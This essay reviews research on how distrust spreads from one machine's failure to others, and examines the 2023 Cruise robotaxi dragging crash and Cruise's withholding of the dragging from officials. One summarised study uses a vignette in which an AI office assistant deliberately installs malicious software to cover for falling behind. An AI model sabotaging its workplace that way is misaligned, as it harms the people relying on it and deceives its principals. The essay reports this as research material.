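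*The AV Blame Game* (2022) argues that companies look for any reason to blame a crash on someone else, such as the safety driver, another motorist or a jaywalker, which lets them avoid fixing the underlying safety problem. A company may also say that its car obeyed the law when it drove in a plainly unsuitable way. If companies behave this way, the public has a further reason to keep pressure on them, because readily accepting their excuses would lead to worse cars.

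The objection justifies some of the extra blame. In the vignettes, participants who were angry at the company could often blame only "the autonomous system". The objection may also justify the extra fault in the judges' first experiment, though less easily, because the same taxi company ran both kinds of car and their accident rates were similar. But the company had more control over its sensors than over its driver's eyes, and nine percentage points is not an absurd amount of extra fault to assign for that difference.

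This explanation can't justify the higher awards for pain and suffering. The pedestrian's injuries were just as painful when a person was driving, and the company had already accepted full liability. It also doesn't explain the forecasting experiments, in which participants had no company to punish and chose the worse forecaster against their own interests.

The company's choice is also a much better reason for blame than for distrust. Someone deciding whether to get into a robotaxi needs to know how it will drive, and the company's motives affect that only if they led it to cut corners. Zhang and colleagues' participants kept the two judgements partly separate. In the bus incident, they blamed the automated system less than the human but didn't trust it more. Their trust in the system after a crash correlated strongly (about 0.6) with their opinion of automated driving before they read about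 any crash, while their blame hardly correlated with that opinion.

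## Experiments on generalising one failure to all machines

Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they would trust the driver that had just crashed. A robotaxi company has more reason to worry about trust in its other cars, because those are the ones customers will ride in. The woman in Dallas had no dealings with the Waymo in Phoenix, but she applied her judgement of it to another car. Researchers have studied this kind of generalisation with cockpit gauges, smart homes, benefits offices and chatbots, but rarely with cars.

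### Faulty gauges and the gauges beside them

In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in the others. Later aviation research mostly suggests that one faulty aid does lower trust in others. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people fly a simulated drone mission while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid of a different reliability. Operators with component-specific trust judge each aid by its own record, while those with system-wide trust judge the aids together, so a bad aid lowers their opinion of a good one.

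The results favoured system-wide trust. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes Keller and Rice's 2010 experiment, in which the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time and an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one. That experiment had only two gauges, so a single bad aid was half of the system. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one bad aid, and trust in the good ones still fell. In the eight-gauge version, false alarms affected trust in the other aids more than missed faults did.

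After studying gauges, Rice and colleagues asked 120 Americans to imagine a four-hour drive in a rental car. In some versions of the drive, the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. Everyone then rated their trust in the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. Rice and colleagues report that the false warning lowered trust in both the light and the other devices. People who said they felt negative about automation failing lost more trust, while age, gender, income and education made no difference. A similar study, in which an airliner's oxygen masks dropped by mistake, had the same results.

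These two studies don't clearly show how far the distrust spread, because their main statistical tests pool the broken device with the working ones. A large drop in trust for the fuel light alone could have produced much the same result. The drivers' reaction also isn't obviously a mistake, since a rental company that sends out a car with a faulty fuel light may have neglected the brakes too.

Making machines look different doesn't seem to stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe an experiment in which some people worked with four similar drones and others with four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust of one drone spread to the rest in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suspect that people noticed the differences but still thought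 of each one as just another drone.

They tried voices instead. In their own experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. The automation worked perfectly at first, and then in one room its reliability fell to 60%. Some students had one voice assistant for the whole house, while others had a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice. With one assistant, the students' trust changed for all four rooms. With four assistants, it fell only for the room with the fault. Yet students in both groups cut back their use of the automation only in the faulty room, so the wider change in trust did not affect what they did. (Little was at stake, of course, if a simulated lamp came on too bright.)

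A robotaxi company that presents its fleet as one driver is like the house with one assistant. If the result carries over to cars, the company could limit the spread of distrust after a crash by giving each car its own name and voice. But this would work by making cars that run the same software seem more independent than they are.

### A failed algorithm in another state

The students in the smart home could see how well the lights in each room worked, but someone who reads about a crash in another city usually knows nothing about how the other cars have performed. The experiments closest to that reader's situation are about government offices. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2022), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 of these experiments with 3,724 people.

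In the first, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, as in the original article, and others read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The second group rated a person working for Kentucky. The table shows the results of this experiment and 11 others like it. (The remaining one repeated the Arkansas experiment with people who lived in the state.)

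| What the algorithm or person got wrong | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments, Britain | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks, Michigan | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan (repeat) | 403 | 5.28 | 4.39 |
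| Social security payments, Britain (repeat) | 400 | 4.69 | 4.23 |
| Disability benefits, Michigan | 304 | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, Michigan (repeat) | 299 | 5.32 | 4.77 |
| Aid to poor families, Michigan | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| Consumer complaints, federal bureau | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a comparison of brands | 299 | 5.14 | 4.46 |
| Monitoring of child abuse, Allegheny County | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 |

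The algorithm's rating is half a point to a full point higher every time. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference: people generalise an algorithm's failure more than a person's. But every participant read about a failure. Without a group that read about no failure, or about a success, the experiments can't show how much the story changed anyone's mind. Some of the gap may come from people who already expected algorithms to be bad at this work.

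The fourth experiment, with 502 people, examined why participants generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Participants first read that 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, so that everyone started with the same error rate in mind. They then read that the algorithm or person in Michigan had got most calculations wrong, and rated an algorithm or person in Arkansas. After that, they rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work across the country were to one another. This perceived homogeneity averaged 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical model, it accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure, and the rest was small enough to be chance.

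However, participants answered the similarity questions after predicting the failure. Someone who has just said that the Arkansas algorithm will probably fail too has a reason to agree that such algorithms are alike. Participants may also have guessed that Michigan and Arkansas had bought the same program. Longoni and colleagues say that agencies use various contractors or build their own systems, but participants didn't know that. Either that guess or a belief that all algorithms are alike would have raised the similarity score. The difference matters for robotaxis because people who think all driving software is alike would distrust every company after a crash, not just the fleet involved.

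Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored low. The average score was about ten. The people in the fraud experiment all worked or had trained in computing or high technology, and they generalised too. The test covered general knowledge, though, so a high scorer might still not know who supplies software to Arkansas.

Another possible reason is that people blame a human mistake on something temporary, such as a bad day, and an algorithm's mistake on something built in. Longoni and colleagues tested this and found it explained none of the gap. But they asked why the algorithm or person did the job, such as whether its motivation was intrinsic, and not why the job went wrong, so the idea still needs a better test.

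The strongest evidence for perceived homogeneity comes from the next experiment, which manipulated it directly. Some of the 403 participants read an extra note saying that states rely on different contractors and that their algorithms "share very few similarities". Without the note, participants rated another algorithm at 5.28 and another person at 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The paper says in one place that the note raised the algorithm's rating, but the reported average fell.) If participants had simply disliked algorithms in general, the gap should have remained. The note was heavy-handed, and participants could probably tell what the researchers wanted, but they were also right to change their answers, because one program's failure is weaker evidence about another program from a different contractor.

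After Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018, Waymo made a similar argument, saying that its own engineering would have avoided the crash (University of Maryland's Smith Brain Trust, 2018). This gave people a reason to judge the two companies separately, although a rival's word is less convincing than a neutral note from a researcher. The argument wouldn't help a company after its own car had crashed, because the rest of its fleet comes from the same contractor.

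In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people who were less comfortable with new technology generalised more. Participants generalised clearly more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's only if they scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort. The average score was 3.4, only slightly above that threshold, so the effect was far from universal.

In the other experiment, human oversight removed the gap between algorithms and people. After reading about Michigan's failed algorithm, some participants rated an Ohio algorithm that would only assist a person making the final decision. They gave it an average of 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an Ohio algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. Longoni and colleagues think the human stops people from seeing the system as alien. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person in Ohio to catch errors that no one was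 checking for in Michigan. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is closer to the algorithm that decides alone.

Three experiments tested whether people would still apply for the service. Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply to an office that used an algorithm than the other participants were to apply to an office that used a person. For disability benefits, the averages were 3.15 for the algorithm and 2.63 for the person, on a scale where 7 means unlikely to apply. Expecting errors accounted for only about a quarter of that difference. Much of the rest may be reluctance to let an algorithm decide at all, which people would have felt before any failure.

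The experiment on brands gives only limited evidence about robotaxi companies. Participants rated another brand's likelihood of failing at 4.21, well below the 5.14 for another algorithm, but they assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. A robotaxi company is a brand whose driver is an algorithm, and the experiment didn't test that combination. Longoni and colleagues also mention research on scandals that spread from one company to another, such as from Burger King to Wendy's. This happens when the company is typical of its industry or the scandal concerns something the whole industry has in common. A crash caused by sensor errors would meet the second condition, since every robotaxi depends on sensors, but a crash caused by inadequate testing at one company might not.

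### Sabotage by one assistant

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing, which the government experiments lack. In its first study, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated how likely that assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do them.

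The sabotage made people think worse of the whole group. The rating for immoral behaviour rose from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbot assistants, and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. Manoli and colleagues call this moral spillover and report no significant difference between the chatbots and the humans, but the rise was about a third of a point larger for the chatbots, and the test only just missed significance (p = 0.07). The first study is therefore weak evidence that spillover is equal for chatbots and humans.

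In the second study, with 684 people, sabotage by an AI raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. Sabotage by a human moved the rating for humans only from 4.05 to 4.15, a difference well within chance. Manoli and colleagues had made three changes since the first study: they gave the assistant a name, Ezal, widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans, and had every participant rate both groups, which may have reminded participants how varied people are.

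Since all three changed together, the study can't show which one mattered. The wider groups are the most likely reason. People may think slightly worse of personal assistants because one was dishonest, but they probably won't think worse of humans in general. For AIs, the rating rose by 1.19 points in the first study and 1.10 in the second, so widening the group from chatbot assistants to all AIs made little difference. That is the more worrying result for robotaxi companies, because it suggests that people may generalise one car's failure beyond its fleet, or even beyond driverless cars.

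"Double standard" is a slightly unfair name for this. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. They also had far more experience of humans, and someone who has known hundreds of people but used only two or three AI systems can reasonably learn more from another AI than from another person. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people don't yet have settled views of AIs, but they did not test any explanation. Their story also involves deliberate wrongdoing, whereas hardly anyone thinks robotaxis crash on purpose.

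### Why people generalise from machines

Longoni and colleagues use group psychology to explain why people see AI systems as alike. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and they place AI far outside their own group. When the researchers asked 300 people to rate how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, humans averaged 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86.

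Research funded by the European Association of Social Psychology weakens this explanation. The association's *Understanding Ingroup Heterogeneity and Outgroup Homogeneity through the Evaluative Information Ecology Model* (2026) reports that participants saw AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as more alike than the members of human out-groups, so being outsiders can't be the only reason that AIs seem alike. In the same project, people saw their own nationality as more varied than Indians or Germans only when they rated their own first. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared only the first group that each person rated.

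In four experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise an AI's errors more widely than a person's. Their paper, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, offers a different explanation, that people believe AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief would explain why people expect the same machine to fail again, but it would explain why they expect a different machine to fail only if they also assume that the other machine had the same flaw to begin with.

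A third explanation is that people expect an AI's performance to vary less than a human's. Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson reported this expectation in a set of six studies with 2,744 people, presented at a conference in 2026 and summarised in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). After an identical change in performance, people revised their view of the AI more than their view of the human. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave people the same information about variability for both.

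Some arithmetic shows how this could work and what it leaves out. Suppose that A performs worse than expected and someone has to decide what to think of B. If abilities and day-to-day performance both follow a bell curve, the sensible change in her view of B is

$$\Delta_B = \rho\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,d$$

Here $d$ is how far A's performance fell short of what she expected, and $\tau$ is how unsure she was beforehand of A's ability and of B's. $\sigma$ is how much one agent's performance varies from day to day, and $\rho$ is how closely she thinks B's ability matches A's, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect match.

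Suppose, using invented numbers, that A scores 20 points below expectation and $\tau$ is 10. If A is a person whose performance varies a lot, with $\sigma$ at 20, the fraction is 0.2 and she lowers her view of A by 4 points. If A is a machine with $\sigma$ at 5, the fraction is 0.8 and she lowers it by 16. If she thinks people have little in common and sets $\rho$ at 0.25, her view of B, another person, drops by 1 point. If she thinks machines have a lot in common and sets $\rho$ at 0.75, her view of B, another machine, drops by 12. Under the single-driver model, $\rho$ is 1 and her view of the second car drops by the full 16 points.

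Schulman and colleagues' finding is about $\sigma$ and Longoni and colleagues' is about $\rho$, so both can be true. Because the two terms multiply, people who believe both will generalise much more than people who believe only one. But Schulman and colleagues' summary describes people revising their view of the agent that had performed, so it doesn't show that low variability alone spreads distrust to other machines.

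The fourth explanation is that people draw the same conclusions from an AI's mistake as they would from a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model at the time. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems people found hard than on those they found easy. Participants predicting its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

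Dreyfuss and Raux then showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Parents who saw the second kind of mistake lost 75% more trust than those who saw the first kind. Afterwards 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group, and 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3%.

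Robotaxis make both kinds of mistake. If projection applies to them, a robotaxi that drives into an overturned lorry in plain view will damage its reputation more than one that hits a child who runs out from between parked cars. This could happen even if the two errors were equally good evidence of how the car drives the rest of the time. But projection describes how people generalise from one task to another for the same AI. It can make them judge the car that failed more harshly, but they need some other belief to extend that judgement to other cars.

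These explanations make different predictions, which the table sets out.

| What people believe | What should make them generalise less | Does one machine's success help other machines? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are all alike | Learning that different companies built them | Yes |
| AI can't learn from errors | Learning that the developer has corrected the error | Unclear |
| AI performs consistently | Learning that its performance varies | Yes, if people also think machines are alike |
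| What is hard for people is hard for AI | Learning that people often make the same error | Yes, if the task is hard for people and machines seem alike |

Researchers have tried the remedies in the first and third rows, and both worked, though the third worked only for judgements of the same machine. Neither the government experiments nor the office experiments used success stories, which would be just as informative. Schulman and colleagues found that improvements changed opinions of an AI more than opinions of a human. The EASP project, however, found that people credited a good deed to their own human group more than to outsiders. So if people see robotaxis mainly as outsiders, a story about one that swerved to save a child should do little to improve their opinion of the others. If they see robotaxis as consistent and alike, the story should improve their opinion of all robotaxis, and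 by more than a similar story about a taxi driver would improve their opinion of taxi drivers.

### One mind in several robots

All these explanations assume that people see two machines as two agents, but under the single-driver model they are one agent with many bodies. Robotics researchers have studied when people think this way. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) summarises four ways a designer can present a robot's identity. Each robot can have its own identity, as a person does, or one identity can move from body to body, control several bodies at once, or share a body with another identity. Researchers also call one identity in several bodies a hive mind.

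A few cues can make people think that a single identity controls several robots. In an experiment by Bejarano and colleagues, participants concluded this about three robots that spoke at the same time in the same voice and called themselves "we".

Bejarano and Williams, in *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, asked whether people distrust a robot's body or its identity. They showed 189 people a video of two flying robots, one purple and one yellow, each with its own name and voice. The purple robot went to work and either found an air leak or caused one. The yellow robot, which had stayed behind, then reported what had happened. In half the videos it used its own voice, and in the other half the purple robot's identity spoke through it.

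When the purple robot had caused the leak, people lost more trust in its identity than in its body, which makes sense because the body didn't decide anything. People also lost trust in the yellow robot's body, although it had only delivered the news. When the purple robot's identity spoke through the yellow robot's body, people also trusted the yellow robot's own identity less.

For a robotaxi fleet, the first of these findings suggests that people who distrust a driving system would distrust every car that runs it, whatever the car looks like. That is a large extrapolation from a short online video of two robots, with only 21 to 27 people in each version. The robots also had separate identities, so the experiment shows distrust spreading to a bystander, not what happens when people believe that one identity drives every car. In an earlier version of the experiment, people thought it less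 reasonable to trust the yellow robot at all after another identity had spoken through it, but Bejarano and Williams could not reproduce that result.

### Tests with cars

Nearly all of this evidence comes from settings that don't involve vehicles. The largest set of experiments is about government offices, the spillover studies are about office assistants, and the work on human projection uses maths problems and parenting advice. None of the participants was deciding whether to get into a vehicle. The rental-car study did involve a car, but the failure involved a fuel light and the distrust spread only within that car.

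*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested whether errors by one automated car change people's trust in such cars generally. Participants saw an automated car repeatedly give wrong explanations of its driving. Their general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly, though they felt less able to understand why such vehicles make decisions. People may keep one car's faults separate from the rest, but a wrong explanation is also a much milder failure than a crash.

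Opinion polls give limited evidence about trust in particular companies. Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016) reports an AlixPartners survey taken after the news of Joshua Brown's death in 2016. People still trusted Silicon Valley companies such as Tesla more than traditional carmakers to supply the technology. The AAA poll that Korosec reported in 2018 covered only driverless vehicles in general.

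An Autolist poll asked 1,326 consumers about companies by name in March and April 2018, after the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes. CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018) reports that Tesla was the company they trusted most for self-driving cars. The poll has no figure from before the crashes, so Tesla may have lost a good deal of trust and still come first. An experiment with 288 Americans, described in The Conversation, also suggests that people distinguish between companies. The Tesla brand reduced the perceived risk of an automated vehicle four times as much as the Ford brand did. That experiment didn't involve a crash, and people may stop distinguishing between brands when they are frightened.

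No published experiment seems to have tested whether one company's crash lowers trust in another company's cars. Researchers could test this simply by showing some people a report of a Waymo crash, others the same report about a Tesla robotaxi, and others an unrelated story, then asking everyone how much they trust each company's cars. People would be judging the fleet if the Waymo report lowered trust only in Waymo, and driverless cars in general if it lowered trust in both companies equally. A fourth group could read about a crash by a human taxi driver and rate other drivers at the same firm, to show how much of the effect is specific to machines.

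Nobody seems to have directly measured whether people hold the single-driver model. Longoni and colleagues asked about a different algorithm in a different state, and Bejarano and colleagues asked who controlled three talking robots. Researchers could instead ask how likely another car from the same fleet would have been to crash in the same place at the same moment. Someone who holds the single-driver model should answer that a crash was almost certain. They might give a much lower figure for another company's car, and a lower one still for a second taxi driver.

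## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the end of its fleet

San Francisco provided an imperfect real-world test of whether one company's crash damages another's standing. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides there at any time of day. On 2 October a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman and dragged her along the street. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 Cruise's majority owner, General Motors (GM), stopped funding robotaxis, while Waymo continued to operate.

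### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

The crash is unusually well documented because Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody in it and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both started across the junction. On the far side, a woman started to cross against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, which threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

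The safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table uses his merged timeline and lists times in seconds after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
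| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

She survived, with severe injuries.

### What the software misjudged

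Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, so the car didn't slow down for a crash one lane away. The software then tracked her only intermittently. The car finally braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

Experts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. She landed at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly. A car that braked when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. Yet Exponent concluded in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.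 Koopman thinks the car could have stopped in time. He adds that it more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows a person two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

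The dragging is much harder to excuse. After a collision, the software determined which part of the car had been hit using tracking data from just before the impact. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar (laser sensors), which detected only a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

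The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop and drove on. Exponent calls the wrong diagnosis the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the wrong diagnosis might have caused no further harm.

The car stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body was resisting its movement. One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', and the software responded as it would to a mechanical problem. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

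Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the narrow sense. The system had done what its design led it to do, so another Cruise car with the same software and map would presumably have done the same in that position. The single-driver model was about right for this crash. Cruise compares well with human drivers on the first impact but badly on what the car did next. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

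Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that making the car wait for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. According to Fortune (2024), it remains unclear what the assistants saw that evening.

### What Cruise told reporters and officials

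That night, Cruise had a legitimate complaint about the early news stories. They blamed its car and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had done so. Cruise counted 165 pieces of coverage, more than for any of its earlier incidents. Its staff began showing reporters a 21-second video of the Nissan hitting the woman, which ended just before the robotaxi reached her. They also told reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

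They did not know about the dragging when they drafted that sentence shortly after midnight. At 3:45 am, an engineer posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees joined a 6:00 meeting where colleagues discussed the dragging. Senior leaders met at 6:45 and decided to leave the public statement as it was. In a message, one employee described them as leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". That afternoon, staff were still giving reporters the sentence about the complete stop, and several outlets published it.

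On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about the dragging, which a local politician had described to him. Cruise chose not to answer. The reporter's article the next day seems to have been the first public report of the dragging.

Cruise planned to show officials the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". On 3 October its staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. In all three meetings a poor internet connection disrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In a fourth meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly. Those officials noticed the car's second movement at once and asked to see it again, as many as six times.

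NHTSA received a copy of the video that day, but the DMV waited ten days for one and the CPUC waited until 19 October. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video to the commission on the first day, but the analyst he spoke to swore that the employee had not. By mid-October, a Highway Patrol official was telling Cruise that his team felt "punked".

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. It found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV missed the dragging. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

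In November 2024 Cruise went further than its lawyers had and accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) explains that the written report Cruise filed the day after the crash left out the dragging. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what any particular employee intended. It still deserves more weight than the lawyers' finding because it was against Cruise's own interests.

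### Penalties for the crash and for the account

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for the order of 24 October. Two concern the danger from the cars, and a third is that Cruise misrepresented safety information. The fourth covers acts or omissions that make testing an unreasonable risk, and here the order cites Cruise's silence about the dragging. The suspension therefore rested about equally on how the car had driven and on what the company had said or omitted.

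The DMV also explicitly extended its judgement of the one car to every Cruise car without a human at the wheel. The car had been operating under Cruise's permit for public service. The DMV suspended both that permit and a separate one for driverless testing, reasoning that cars under the testing permit might also be unable to respond safely to a pedestrian. It did not suspend the permit for testing with a safety driver.

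Cruise's own engineers had raised the same possibility the day after the crash and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event, and Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But a rare event can expose a fault in every car, and in November Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems to install software that would have kept the car still.

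The later penalties were all for the account Cruise gave.

| Date | Consequence | For the driving? | For the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV suspends driverless permits | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 driving systems | Yes | No |
| June 2024 | CPUC penalty of $112,500 | No | Yes |
| September 2024 | NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million | No | Yes |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 | No | Yes |

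The CPUC penalty was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order* covers two reports that omitted the dragging, one filed a day after the crash and the other on 11 October. It also records that Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

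Those four corrections matter for trust because an incomplete report makes people doubt the company's other reports, including the ones that show its cars are safe. New software can fix a driving fault, but this doubt reasonably applies to the company's entire fleet, whatever software it runs, though not to another company's reports.

### Whether the damage reached Waymo

Vogt expected the suspension to hurt the rest of the industry as well as Cruise. He recalled asking the DMV's director, in a last call, whether this was "what we want to do for the industry". But the order applied only to Cruise. In a November 2024 letter to the county transportation authority, Waymo (2024) described a service that people could use throughout San Francisco at any time of day.

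Local opinion had also become more favourable by 2025. GrowSF, a political group that endorses candidates, asked San Francisco voters about driverless cars in September 2023, a few weeks before the crash, and again in July 2025. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support rose from 44% to 67% and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The most common reason supporters gave was that the cars were safer than human drivers.

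The San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters after self-driving cars had become a common sight, according to a Mass Transit article. Of those voters, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% viewed them negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Support was lower than in GrowSF's poll, perhaps because the Chronicle let people give a mixed answer.

These polls show that the crash did not turn San Francisco against driverless cars for long, though it may have done so briefly. GrowSF's two polls are 22 months apart, so support could have dropped to 30% that winter and recovered before the second poll.

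The earlier GrowSF poll is also a poor measure of opinion before any damage, because Cruise had already had several high-profile incidents by September 2023. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the city's earlier scepticism to such incidents, "particularly with Cruise", so the 44% may already reflect some spillover onto Waymo. By 2025 Cruise was gone, and a voter asked about driverless cars was probably thinking of Waymo. Some of the rise may therefore come from people judging a different fleet.

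Waymo was expanding throughout this period, which makes the comparison even harder. More residents were riding in its cars or walking past them every day, and that could have raised support enough to outweigh any loss from the Cruise crash. Waymo's growth therefore doesn't prove that the crash did it no harm. A better test would compare its weekly rides in San Francisco just before 2 October, just after it, and after 24 October with those in Phoenix, where the crash was less of a local story.

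Hostility towards Waymo isn't good evidence of spillover either. The city asked the CPUC to halt the expansion of Cruise and Waymo in August 2023 and requested a rehearing on both permits in September, according to a list of filings kept by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Activists also disabled Waymos that year by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Such attacks would suggest spillover only if they became more frequent after the crash. Claims Journal reported in June 2024 that regulators were also scrutinising Waymo and Amazon's Zoox heavily, but both had had crashes of their own.

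Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, counted Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis. But a carmaker can give up on robotaxis because they cost too much, and Tesla was planning to start its own service at the time. If the Cruise crash had discredited the whole idea, it should have discouraged Tesla and Waymo too.

### Whether one crash ended Cruise

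Cruise was in trouble before the October 2023 crash, although people often say that one crash destroyed the company. The day after the CPUC's vote in August 2023, about ten of its cars stopped and blocked streets in the North Beach district, according to Mission Local's *Cruise autonomous vehicles malfunction and clog up North Beach*. About a week after the vote, one of its robotaxis collided with a fire engine, and a passenger was hurt. The DMV then halved the company's permitted driverless fleet of 300 cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Hull and Welch (2023) reported that the October suspension followed a string of high-profile accidents.

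These incidents probably made the DMV less patient, but the service continued until the dragging in the October crash stopped it. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, Cruise's account would have been true, and most of the blame would have remained with the Nissan's driver.

I doubt that Cruise could have prevented the suspension just by describing the dragging to everyone on the first morning, since two of the DMV's four grounds were about the cars. Quinn Emanuel, however, called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that candour would have been enough.

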